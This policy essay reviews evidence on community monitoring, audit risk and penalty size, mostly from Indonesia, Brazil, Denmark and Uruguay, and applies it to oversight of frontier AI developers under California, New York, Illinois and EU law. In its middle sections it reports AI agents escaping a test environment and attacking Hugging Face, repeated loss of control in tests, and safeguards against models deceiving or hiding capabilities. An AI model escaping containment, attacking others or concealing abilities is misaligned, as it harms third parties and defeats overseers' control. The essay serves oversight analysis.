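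The villagers also had no way to discipline a nurse. They couldn't tell from a poor report card whether the nurse was neglecting patients or the government had failed to send supplies, and the staff could always blame the government. Local officials, who do have authority over health workers, attended some of the meetings. Where they did, the programme's effect on treatment quality was nearly twice as large, although villagers there applied no more pressure than elsewhere. The officials chose which meetings to attend, so they may have gone to places that would have improved anyway.

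### What people need in order to monitor

In *Community monitoring interventions to curb corruption and increase access and quality*, Molina, Carella and colleagues (2016) reviewed 15 studies from Asia, Africa and Latin America and concluded that community monitoring can reduce corruption. But it often doesn't. Among studies outside health care, Raffler and colleagues count four with weak effects, including Olken's, and six with more promising ones. Olken's road experiment alone is not enough to dismiss community monitoring, but the wider evidence gives no reason to rely on it either.

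The trials suggest that monitors need a personal stake in the result, as the Indonesian workers had in their wages. Monitors also need information they can understand about the people they are watching, and the cheaper Ugandan programme failed without it. Someone with power also has to respond to what the monitors find. Patients in the second Ugandan trial had a strong stake and a report card with pictures for those who couldn't read. But they had no power over the staff, and they didn't put any extra pressure on them.

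An experiment by Guy Grossman and Kristin Michelitch, which Raffler and colleagues cite, supports the point about power. Telling Ugandan voters how their politicians had performed led the politicians to do better only in competitive constituencies, where voters could plausibly remove them. No experiment has randomly varied stake, information and power separately, so this list is a reasonable reading of mixed results, not an established finding.

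### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In AI, the monitors are often small non-profits. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which had taken effect little more than a month earlier. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released the week before.

The Midas Project needed only public documents to make its case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that this was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. For models at that level, the framework calls for safeguards in case the model itself misbehaves, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards. Before SB 53, this would have been at most a broken promise, but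 now it was potentially illegal.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI had given this narrower reading in the safety report it published with the model.

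Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also questioned whether OpenAI could know that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

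Outsiders could find the apparent contradiction, but they couldn't settle most of the questions it raised.

| Question | What would answer it | Who can see that |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model reach the "high" level? | OpenAI's announcement | Anyone |
| Does the framework require the safeguards for every such model? | The text of the framework | Anyone, though readers disagree |
| Did the model lack long-range autonomy? | Full test results, or new tests with deep access | OpenAI; users of the released model can see part of the answer |
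| Did OpenAI hold the narrow reading before it knew the model's results? | Internal messages and minutes | Staff, or an investigator who can demand the records |

The last question matters most for judging OpenAI's good faith. OpenAI may have always read its rule narrowly and explained it badly, which would be a drafting mistake, or it may have adopted that reading once the safeguards threatened to delay a release, which would mean it changed the rule to suit itself. The public documents would be the same in either case.

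In September, the Midas Project made a second complaint, which depends much less on interpretation than the first. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier in any category. The Midas Project counts at least three violations.

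OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements. But the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. Anyone can see that a safety report is missing a promised tier, so this complaint is much easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally, but readers of the safety reports couldn't tell.

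### What California did next

When Nolan asked about the February complaint, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There is still no public sign that the state has acted on the complaint.

A real incident brought a much stronger response. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

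California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. But his accusations are similar to the Midas Project's. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

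OpenAI says it learned of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, which had everything monitors seem to need. Hugging Face had a direct stake in the security of its own computers and could see what was happening on them, and a state with subpoena power took up the case. The Midas Project had only documents to work from and was defending an interest it shared with everyone else.

Hugging Face could catch only the agents that attacked it. OpenAI has told the California Attorney General that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). Someone who read everything the company published would have known about no more than a third of them. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information,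 blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

### Scoring companies against their promises

Other outsiders check promises systematically instead of waiting for a suspicious release. METR's count of published safety frameworks is a scorecard with a single item. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) is more detailed. It breaks the eight commitments that companies made in 2023 into specific points and scores 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed.

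OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the files a thief would need to run a trained model. The average score on that promise was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company that scores zero may still have strong security that it prefers not to describe to potential thieves. A company can also earn points by describing a good procedure that its staff skip when a deadline is close. OpenAI's high score covered its conduct before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack doesn't refute the score. But this kind of scoring could not have revealed weak monitoring inside a test environment.

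Scorecards work best for promises that a company keeps by publishing something, such as a framework, a safety report or a risk tier. Unlike a single complaint, they also let customers and journalists compare companies on the same points. But companies may improve what they disclose and change nothing else. No known randomized experiment has tested whether a poor score makes an AI company keep more of its promises.

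### What employees can see

The people who run an evaluation know when it took place, which results they left out, and whether a manager overruled their conclusions. They also work with experimental models that the public never sees. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes some protections from such models during testing, and that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. An employee with access to the logs could have noticed any such signs, which a watchdog group could not have found by reading safety reports.

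Unlike the villagers, employees can see enough, but if they speak up they can lose their jobs, their shares in the company and future work in a small industry. SB 53 reduces some of these risks by barring developers from punishing covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for "catastrophic" is high, roughly an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

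Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to their directors at least every three months. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee has shown that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

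The protection has important gaps:

- It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a falsified result falls outside it, although California's general whistleblower law should protect that engineer for reporting a suspected breach of the law to the government.
- It leaves out contractors, including the outside testers whom a developer invites in.
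- It does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist or to a group such as the Midas Project.

The third gap is between the people who know most and the people most willing to complain in public. It exists for a good reason, because files about dangerous capabilities could do harm if they leaked. But it means that an employee with evidence about something like GPT-5.3-Codex has to take it directly to the state, and SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to tell a complainant what happened next.

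A watchdog complaint can still be useful if the state treats it as a reason to investigate. A group that finds a contradiction between two public documents gives investigators a precise question to ask and shows employees which facts would matter. But without an audit or an insider, the group can't find out whether the testers tried hard enough or discover an incident that nobody disclosed.

California could make such complaints more effective by publishing a reply to each serious one within a fixed time, even if the reply is only that the wording was too vague to enforce. Raffler and colleagues suggest that people may not bother to monitor when they see no chance of a sanction. Their trial didn't test this directly, but a public reply would cost the state little compared with a lawsuit and show developers that somebody with power reads the complaints.

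## How much does the chance of being audited matter?

Olken's experiment did not show how much a chance of audit between 4% and 100% deters cheating. A regulator with a limited budget needs to know this to decide how many organisations its auditors should cover. If a 25% chance deters almost as much cheating as certainty, the same auditors can cover four times as many organisations with little loss of deterrence at each. If cheating falls only when an audit is nearly certain, spreading the same auditors across more organisations would deter little cheating.

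Experiments in several countries have since partly answered this question, with mixed results. In Brazil, raising the actual risk of an audit from 5% to 25% sharply reduced corruption in public purchasing. But when tax authorities told different people different odds of being audited, those told higher odds often behaved much like those told lower odds.

### From 5% to 25% in Brazil

Brazil's federal audit agency, the CGU, chooses which municipalities to audit by lottery. Most faced a risk of about 5% a year. In May 2009, the CGU randomly drew 120 municipalities and announced that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised each one's risk to 25%. It also wrote to their mayors. In *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Litschig and Zamboni (2011) compared the audit findings from those 30 with findings from 90 municipalities that had faced the usual risk and were drawn in March and May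 2010.

In the ordinary municipalities, about 18% of the audited money went to purchases that showed signs of corruption, such as sham tenders or contracts split up to avoid competitive bidding. The higher audit risk cut that share by about 10 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 17 points. Almost all of the reduction came from purchases where officials could restrict who could bid.

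The same auditors also checked local health services, but the higher risk of an audit had no effect on them. There was plenty of room for improvement, since 63% of households in the ordinary municipalities said their health post was not usually open when it should have been. The higher risk also did not affect fraud in a cash benefit programme, but there was little fraud to begin with, and neighbours and local officials can see for themselves how many children a family has.

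Litschig and Zamboni attribute the contrast to differences in how easily wrongdoing can be proved and how severely it is punished. Purchasing officials have to document every step, and they can go to prison for fraud. An absent nurse risks at most losing a job, and can dispute a patient's word. In the expected-loss formula, the audit probability rose equally for everyone, but in the clinics it was multiplied by a much smaller detection probability and sanction. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly because the lottery didn't assign penalties or paperwork.

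The Brazilian study relied on the auditors' own findings to measure corruption, whereas Olken's used independent engineers who dug holes. Part of the measured fall may therefore be officials getting better at hiding corruption. But the researchers also found a clear fall in irregularities that are very hard to hide, such as using a closed tender where the law requires an open one. They could not rule out that officials moved corruption to funds the CGU doesn't audit, or waited until the year of higher risk was over. Even so, this is the best evidence that a moderate risk of audit can deter organisations, provided that auditors can prove the offence and the penalty is serious.

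### Does the number itself matter?

The Brazilian mayors were all told the same audit probability, whereas the Danish tax authority tested two. In spring 2008, a month before the filing deadline, it sent letters to two thirds of a sample of about 25,000 employees. Half of the letters said that the authority would definitely audit the recipient, and the other half said that it would audit half of the people in the recipient's group. The remaining third received no letter.

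The Danish tax authority sends taxpayers a return it has already filled in, which they can correct. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, found that 13.4% of employees who got no audit letter made a correction. The letters raised that figure by 1.65 percentage points, and nearly all the extra corrections increased the tax due. Letters giving a 100% chance of an audit had about twice the effect of those giving a 50% chance. Since Denmark normally audits 4.2% of taxpayers, honesty seems to rise by about the same amount with each extra percentage point of risk, assuming that people who got no letter had a roughly correct idea of their risk. But going from 50% to 100% raised the tax paid by only 0.05%, according to Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*.

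Bérgolo and colleagues ran an experiment on firms, which had much more opportunity to cheat. In August 2015, Uruguay's tax authority wrote to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms that paid value added tax (VAT). Because every firm got a letter, the researchers could separate the effect of mentioning audits from the effect of hearing from the tax authority. Many of the letters gave the chance of an audit within three years and the usual penalty for evasion. The researchers calculated these figures separately for each letter from a random sample of 50 similar firms. Two similar firms could therefore receive quite different figures by luck, with the chance of an audit ranging from 2% to 25%, without anyone lying to them.

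Adding the audit figures raised VAT payments by 6.3% over the following year (p = 0.013), which would mean evasion fell by about a quarter. But payments rose by 8.8% among firms with the lowest stated risks, between 2% and 5%, and by 5.6% among those with the highest, between 19% and 25%. Overall, one extra percentage point of stated risk was associated with only 0.03% more VAT, though the margin of error includes increases of up to about 0.4%.

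In a follow-up survey, owners who had received no audit figures put their chance of an audit at 41% on average, when the true figure was about 12%. Owners who had received the figures guessed 35%. The letters with the figures had apparently made audits seem less likely, yet the firms paid more. The size of the drop is uncertain because only about 500 firms answered this part of the survey, nine months after the letters.

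The Uruguayan authority also told a separate group of about 4,000 high-risk firms that they had either a 25% or a 50% chance of being audited the next year, and it promised the researchers that it would carry out audits at those rates. The 50% group later paid roughly 9% more VAT than the 25% group (p = 0.07). But before the letters went out, it had paid less than the 25% group by almost as large a margin, so Bérgolo and colleagues suspect the later difference was due to chance. This part of the experiment is too imprecise to show that firms ignore real differences in risk. Bérgolo and colleagues also cite a German experiment on a church tax, in which stated audit risks of 10%, 20% and 50% had statistically indistinguishable effects.

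Letters about audits modestly increase tax compliance on average. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2025) combines the results of many experiments with such letters, in which about a quarter of taxpayers complied without any prompting. A simple reminder raised that share by 2.7 percentage points, and a message about audits or penalties added another 3.2 points. Nearly half of a threatening letter's effect may therefore come from reminding people to pay. In an earlier version of the analysis, Antinyan and Asatryan found that the effects weakened over time and that selective reporting had somewhat inflated them.

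### Who has room to cheat?

An audit threat can only change the behaviour of people who could otherwise break the rules undetected. In January 1995, Minnesota's revenue department told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would "closely examine" the returns they were about to file. Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian (2001), in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, compared them with taxpayers who got no letter. People on low and middle incomes who got the letter paid more tax than the year before, relative to the comparison group. The effect was much stronger for those with business or farm income, which no employer reports or withholds tax from. It was not statistically significant among people who neither had such income nor paid tax in advance instalments.

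People with incomes above $100,000 seemed to do the opposite, and reported owing less tax. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998) suggests that these taxpayers may see an audit as a negotiation, which would give them a reason to start with a low offer. Slemrod explains in the University of Michigan's *Tax time brings out procrastinators and evaders* that most of them already used professional tax preparers, so the letter didn't simply send them to an adviser, but their conversations with those preparers may have changed.

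The drop among high earners is at most a hint that well-advised people respond to an announced audit differently from everyone else. The state's own report, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman 1996), describes high earners' reaction as mixed and the net effect on their taxes as slight. Kleven and colleagues note that the drop was not statistically significant.

The Danish study has stronger evidence on the opportunity to evade tax. A year before the letters, the tax authority had audited a random half of 42,784 taxpayers without warning. The auditors found that people had failed to declare 0.3% of the income that an employer, bank or other third party had reported to the authority, and 37% of the income that no third party had reported.

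The 37% figure is somewhat misleading because self-reported gains and losses nearly cancel out, which leaves a small total to divide by. If we count only positive income, people hid 0.2% of what third parties reported and 15.8% of what they reported themselves, which is still a very large gap. The lottery decided whom to audit, not which income third parties reported, so honest people might have had more third-party-reported income. But the gap also appears within self-employment income, where people hid 0.9% of the part that a third party had reported and 11.6% of the rest. The most likely reason is that a computer can compare two reports of the same payment, so it will almost certainly catch a lie even if no auditor looks at the return.

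### What happens after the auditors leave?

In the simplest economic theory, an audit has no effect on later behaviour, because taxpayers already know the odds of being audited. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) describe two ways real people might depart from this. An audit may convince them that audits are more common than they thought. Or they may assume that the auditors won't be back for a while and cheat more. Economists call this second response, which has appeared in laboratory experiments, the bomb-crater effect, after the belief that a second shell won't land in the same hole.

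In the year after Denmark's random audits, reported income rose by 2,554 kroner (about $500) more per person in the audited half than in the unaudited half. That difference was 45% of the amount the auditors had found, and nearly all of it was self-reported income. The threatening letters that followed made little clear difference to people who had just been audited, perhaps because they already expected another audit.

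However, Danish inspectors contacted people only when they thought they had found something, so most taxpayers who knew about their audit had seen it find a problem. Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* reports a laboratory experiment that varied how much hidden income an audit uncovered. People became more honest after audits that uncovered a lot and less honest after audits that missed a lot.

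The evidence on companies comes from comparing audited firms with similar unaudited ones, rather than from randomly assigned audits. In Rwanda, Kotsogiannis, Salvadori and colleagues (2021) estimate that audited businesses reported 20.7% more taxable income the following year, though the effect depended on the type of audit. VATT, a Finnish research institute, followed about 40,000 audited firms and also concluded that audits raise revenue by changing how firms behave. Tax authorities choose firms that look suspicious, so these studies are reliable only if the unaudited firms are similar enough to the audited ones.

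A frontier developer always knows that it is being audited, and its staff know about problems that the auditor missed. If the first auditors hired under the White House accord read policies and interview managers but miss a fault that half the safety team knew about, the company will learn that audits are easy to pass. A weak first round could therefore do more harm than a late one, which is a reason not to rush the first audits just to have something to show. Only one laboratory experiment and common sense support this conclusion.

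### Do offenders calculate?

The tax experiments fit three different pictures of the person who is tempted to cheat. One is a calculating offender, who weighs the likely gain against the likely loss. A taxpayer who cares only about money and doesn't mind risk will evade a dollar of tax if

*p × (1 + θ) < 1*

where *p* is the chance of being caught and *θ* is the penalty for each dollar evaded, on top of the dollar itself. In Uruguay, *p* was about 0.117 even if every audit uncovered everything, and *θ* was about 0.306. The expected cost of evading a dollar was therefore 0.117 × 1.306, or about 15 cents. On these figures, firms should have evaded all their VAT, whereas by one estimate they evaded about 26%.

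Bérgolo and colleagues adjusted the model to fit this by assuming that firms disliked risk and could also be caught in other ways. The adjusted model predicted that one extra percentage point of audit risk would raise VAT payments by about 4.5%. The effect they measured was around 150 times smaller. Even if firms only half believed the figures in the letters, the predicted effect was far too large.

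Another possibility is that offenders weigh the odds but get them badly wrong. The Uruguayan owners thought audits were more than three times as common as they were. But misjudgment cannot be the whole explanation, because firms paid more after the letters lowered their estimates.

Or perhaps people rarely think about audits until they are reminded that someone is watching. Bérgolo and colleagues doubt that a reminder alone would have kept working for a year. They prefer a related explanation, that the thought of an audit frightens people and frightened people pay little attention to probabilities, which is why their title compares audits to scarecrows.

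These pictures lead to different predictions for a large company.

| If offenders mainly... | Raising the odds should... | A company with lawyers and a compliance team would probably... |
|---|---|---|
| calculate | reduce cheating wherever an auditor could prove it | estimate the risk for each commitment, and take most care where proof is easy |
| misjudge the odds | work only if people notice and believe it | replace its guesses with good estimates, so that exaggerated fears fade |
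| react to reminders or fear | make little difference | need no reminder, although individual managers might still fear being blamed |

The Uruguayan experiment left out the largest firms, partly because a letter might never have reached the person who decided how much tax to pay. No experiment described here tested a large corporation with specialist staff. Such a company seems more likely than a shopkeeper to calculate its legal risks, since it employs people to do so. Regulators should therefore not count on a frightening letter to make developers comply, and should expect them to notice what auditors can and can't prove.

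A company's decisions depend on more than one person, though. An engineer who signs off on a test may worry about being questioned personally, even if the company's lawyers think an audit is unlikely. A compliance team losing an argument about a release date can point to an upcoming audit. Both effects are plausible for AI developers, but none of these experiments measured them.

### One company, hundreds of claims

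Brazil has more than 5,000 municipalities, so its audit agency has to choose which ones to audit. Fewer than ten companies train the most capable AI models. If a regulator audited three of six developers at random each year, it would save the cost of three audits but leave the other three developers unchecked that year. The savings are too small to justify that, given what is at stake, so regulators should audit every developer.

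The probability that matters is then the chance that an auditor checks a particular claim. Suppose a developer releases five models in a year and makes 40 checkable safety claims about each, 200 in all. If the auditor has time to examine 20 of them properly, each claim has a 10% chance of being checked, even though the company is certain to be audited. Knowing that every developer has an auditor therefore reveals very little about the risk of getting caught over any particular claim. Olken's guaranteed audits were different because each covered a single village project with one set of accounts.

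If auditors look only at released models and test results, experimental models kept inside the company and decisions to skip a test have no chance of being checked. The Brazilian result suggests that a risk of audit well short of certainty can deter, but only where there are documents to prove the offence. Developers should therefore have to keep a complete list of their models and a dated record of each major safety decision, so that an auditor can pick any of them. This inference is fairly strong, since it follows from the arithmetic as well as the experiment. We can't tell from the experiments what chance of an audit would be high enough for AI.

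The Danish tax returns suggest that getting the same information from a third party is a cheaper way to raise the chance of detection. Most of what developers say about safety is like self-reported income, but some of it could have a second source. A cloud provider could report how much computing power a training run used, and an outside tester could send its results directly to both the regulator and the developer. Victims could also report incidents, as Hugging Face did when it told OpenAI about the attack by OpenAI's agents. Third-party reports wouldn't help with judgements such as whether a safeguard is good enough, because no third party holds a matching record.

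### Should developers know the odds?

In Minnesota and Indonesia, people who knew that an audit was coming generally behaved better than people who faced the usual, unstated risk. But their real risk had also gone up, so we can't tell whether announcing it helped. Uruguay's letters are a better test, because adding audit figures to them didn't change any firm's real risk. Firms that received the figures still paid more VAT than firms that received only the general letter. The figures seem to have lowered owners' estimates of the risk, so the mention of audits may have mattered more than the figures themselves.

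A tax authority that audits few firms might still prefer not to disclose its audit rate, because taxpayers who learn how low the risk is might eventually evade more tax. AI developers are so few that their lawyers would soon find out who had been audited and how thoroughly, so secrecy would be unlikely to work on them for long. A regulator that hinted at close scrutiny but seldom carried it out would lose its credibility within a year or two.

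The better course is to announce that every developer will be audited but keep secret which claims, models and decisions the auditor will examine. The experiments support announcing the audits, but the case for secrecy rests on simple theory. If a developer in the example above knew in advance which 20 claims the auditor would check, the chance of being checked would fall from 10% to zero for the other 180.

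## How large must the penalty be?

Regulators can raise the chance of catching a violation by auditing every developer and keeping secret which claims the auditor will check. But to deter violations, the penalty must also exceed what the company gained. Under the new American state laws, the highest fine for a first violation is $1 million, probably far less than a large developer could gain by releasing a model a few weeks early. The European Union can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which could exceed a billion dollars.

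### When a violation stops paying

The usual method for calculating how large a penalty must be comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), he treated an offender as someone who weighs the expected results of breaking the law against those of obeying it. For a developer considering skipping a safeguard, let *a* be the audit probability for that safeguard, *d* the detection probability, *S* the monetary sanction, and *G* what the company gains by skipping it.

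If nobody proves the omission, the company is better off by *G*. If somebody does, it ends up with *G* − *S*. The chance of the second outcome is *a × d*, so the average result is

*(1 − a × d) × G + a × d × (G − S) = G − a × d × S*

Skipping the safeguard stops paying when this falls below zero, which happens when

*a × d × S > G*

Suppose that skipping a safeguard spares the company a delay that would cost it $100 million, and that *a × d* is 50%. The expected loss from a $1 million fine would be $0.5 million, and the sanction would have to exceed $200 million to deter the company. If *a × d* were only 5%, the sanction would have to exceed $2 billion. If the company had a turnover of $50 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, which would deter it if *a × d* were above about 7%.

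Under the formula, a company that is caught keeps its gain. If a court also took back the $100 million, a fine of just over $100 million would be enough at *a × d* = 0.5, because the company would have an equal chance of gaining $100 million and losing slightly more.

The condition also assumes that the company cares only about its average profit, estimates the odds correctly and can be caught only through an audit. A leak or an accident may also expose the omission, which makes the chance of getting caught higher than *a × d*. But a manager whose bonus depends on the release date may not worry much about a fine that the shareholders will pay. The small firms in the Uruguayan tax experiment did not behave as the calculation predicts, but a developer with a legal department probably comes closer.

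Becker also pointed out that a government can save money by auditing less and fining more. Halving the audits and doubling the fine leaves the expected loss unchanged, and a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one. This approach works poorly for AI safety because no company can pay more than it owns, and a court may want stronger proof before it imposes a very large fine, which would lower *d*. A fine collected after a catastrophe also doesn't undo the harm.

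### What the laws allow

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. A developer can incur the penalty by failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about its safety practices, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. Under the California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025), only the attorney general can sue for it.

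The penalty section of New York's RAISE Act, *Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026), sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) sets the same limits and also applies them to a developer that fails to have its yearly audit.

Both states also have a small daily fine, but it covers only the statement in which a developer registers its name, addresses, owners and contacts. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a missing or uncorrected statement costs the developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A developer that keeps ignoring its safety framework faces no daily fine.

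Article 101 of the EU's AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap for any company with turnover above €500 million. When setting a fine, the European Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. The article mentions "periodic penalty payment" in passing but sets no daily rate.

The last column of the table shows the expected loss in the illustration, with *a × d* at 0.5.

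| Law | Highest fine | How fines can add up | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | By violation, with no daily fine | $0.5 million |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | By violation, plus $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration | $0.5 million, then $1.5 million |
| European Union | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No rate per violation or per day, but duration affects the amount | $750 million at a turnover of $50 billion |

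A state fine alone could not deter the violation in the example even if audits always succeeded, because the expected loss from one violation would still be only $1 million. Without better detection, California's attorney general would have to prove more than 200 separate violations, and win the maximum fine for each, to make *S* large enough. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. If a developer releases three models without the risk assessment it promised for each, that could be three violations or one continuing failure. The Midas Project counted at least three violations in its September complaint against OpenAI. If the state accepted only those three, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

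A $1 million fine may still work for duties that cost little to fulfil. Publishing a finished assessment is cheap, so a company gains little by withholding it, unless the assessment would embarrass the company.

Legislators had considered much larger penalties. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York cut its own limits from $10 million and $30 million to the present $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped the penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million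 for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. In the example, a $100 million fine would still have been too small unless detection was certain, but a $300 million fine would have been enough at *a × d* = 0.5.

The EU's maximum fine is large enough in theory, but the Commission doesn't have to impose it. The law requires fines to be proportionate, and the Commission must take into account any commitments the company made under the code of practice. If it imposed a tenth of the maximum ($150 million in the example), *a × d* would have to exceed 67% rather than 7%.

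How close the EU can get to either figure depends partly on staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) gives its evaluators unusually good access. They can demand the same access to a model as the company's own employees have, and can make the company switch off any logging that would show what they are testing. This raises *d* for any claim they examine, but 36 people can't examine very many claims.

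A fine that is too small might even reduce compliance. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) describes an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to charge parents a small fine for collecting their children late. Lateness at those six centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service. Ten day-care centres are weak evidence about AI companies, but a developer's managers could similarly come to see a $1 million fine as a cost of releasing on time.

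### Prosecution in Brazil

The best evidence that the effect of audits depends on their consequences comes from Brazil's municipal audit lottery, which the previous experiment on audit risk also used. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), by Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, studied how an audit affects a municipality's later behaviour. The lottery selected some municipalities more than once, so the researchers could compare municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit, knowing that chance had determined which group each was in.

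The earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the likelihood of legal action against the municipality's officials, such as a police operation or a conviction, by 20%. The 8% is the effect that remained after an audit had ended. It is much smaller than the effects of the Indonesian audits or of the higher audit risk in Brazil, but those experiments changed the risk of a future audit.

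Avis and colleagues then asked why corruption had fallen. Voters may have removed corrupt mayors, or the remaining mayors may have feared losing the next election or facing prosecution and other consequences outside elections. The researchers built a mathematical model of how mayors decide, using the fact that some could run again and others had reached their term limit. They estimated that most of the reduction came from the consequences outside elections.

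The lottery supports the 8% and 20% estimates, but it did not assign prosecutions or elections, so the split between legal and electoral penalties depends on whether the model describes mayors correctly. The model's explanation is reasonable and fits the earlier finding that the threat of an audit reduced corruption in purchasing, where officials risked prison, but had no effect on health workers' absences. In Indonesia, however, audits reduced theft even though auditors rarely found enough evidence to prosecute anyone, so the consequences don't always have to involve a court.

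In Brazil, an official who stole risked prison or losing office. The fines in the American AI laws fall on the company, and an executive who overrules the safety team could have moved to another job by the time the company pays. We can therefore infer little from the Brazilian result about the effect of such fines.

### Publicity as a sanction

Publicity can hurt a company far more than a small fine, and it costs a regulator very little. Matthew Johnson measured its effect in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about workplaces whose fines exceeded a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. Johnson compared what happened after inspections that led to fines just above the cutoff with what happened after those that led to fines just below it.

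A press release led to about 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and those workplaces also had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement in compliance. The evidence suggests employers worried about how their own workers would react.

OSHA used a rule rather than a lottery to choose which cases to publicize, so this was a natural experiment. The comparison is still fairly convincing because a workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000. We can learn less from it about workplaces with very small or very large fines.

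Publicity could affect AI developers differently from the employers Johnson studied. Most of the benefit Johnson found was at the many neighbouring workplaces, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Newspapers also report on those developers every day, so one more critical story may add little. However, skilled AI researchers can easily find another job, so if fear of workers' reactions made employers careful, developers may have even more reason to worry. An official finding that a company broke a specific promise should also matter more than an accusation from a watchdog group. On balance, publicity seems likely to help, but we can't assume that the 73% and 210-inspection figures apply to AI developers.

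California gives up much of this benefit for incidents. Companies' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the yearly summary the state will publish from 2027 must be anonymized. A lawsuit would be public, but a company could report a string of incidents without its customers or most of its employees hearing about them. Illinois will require each developer to publish its auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, which is closer to what OSHA did.

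### When does it pay to come forward?

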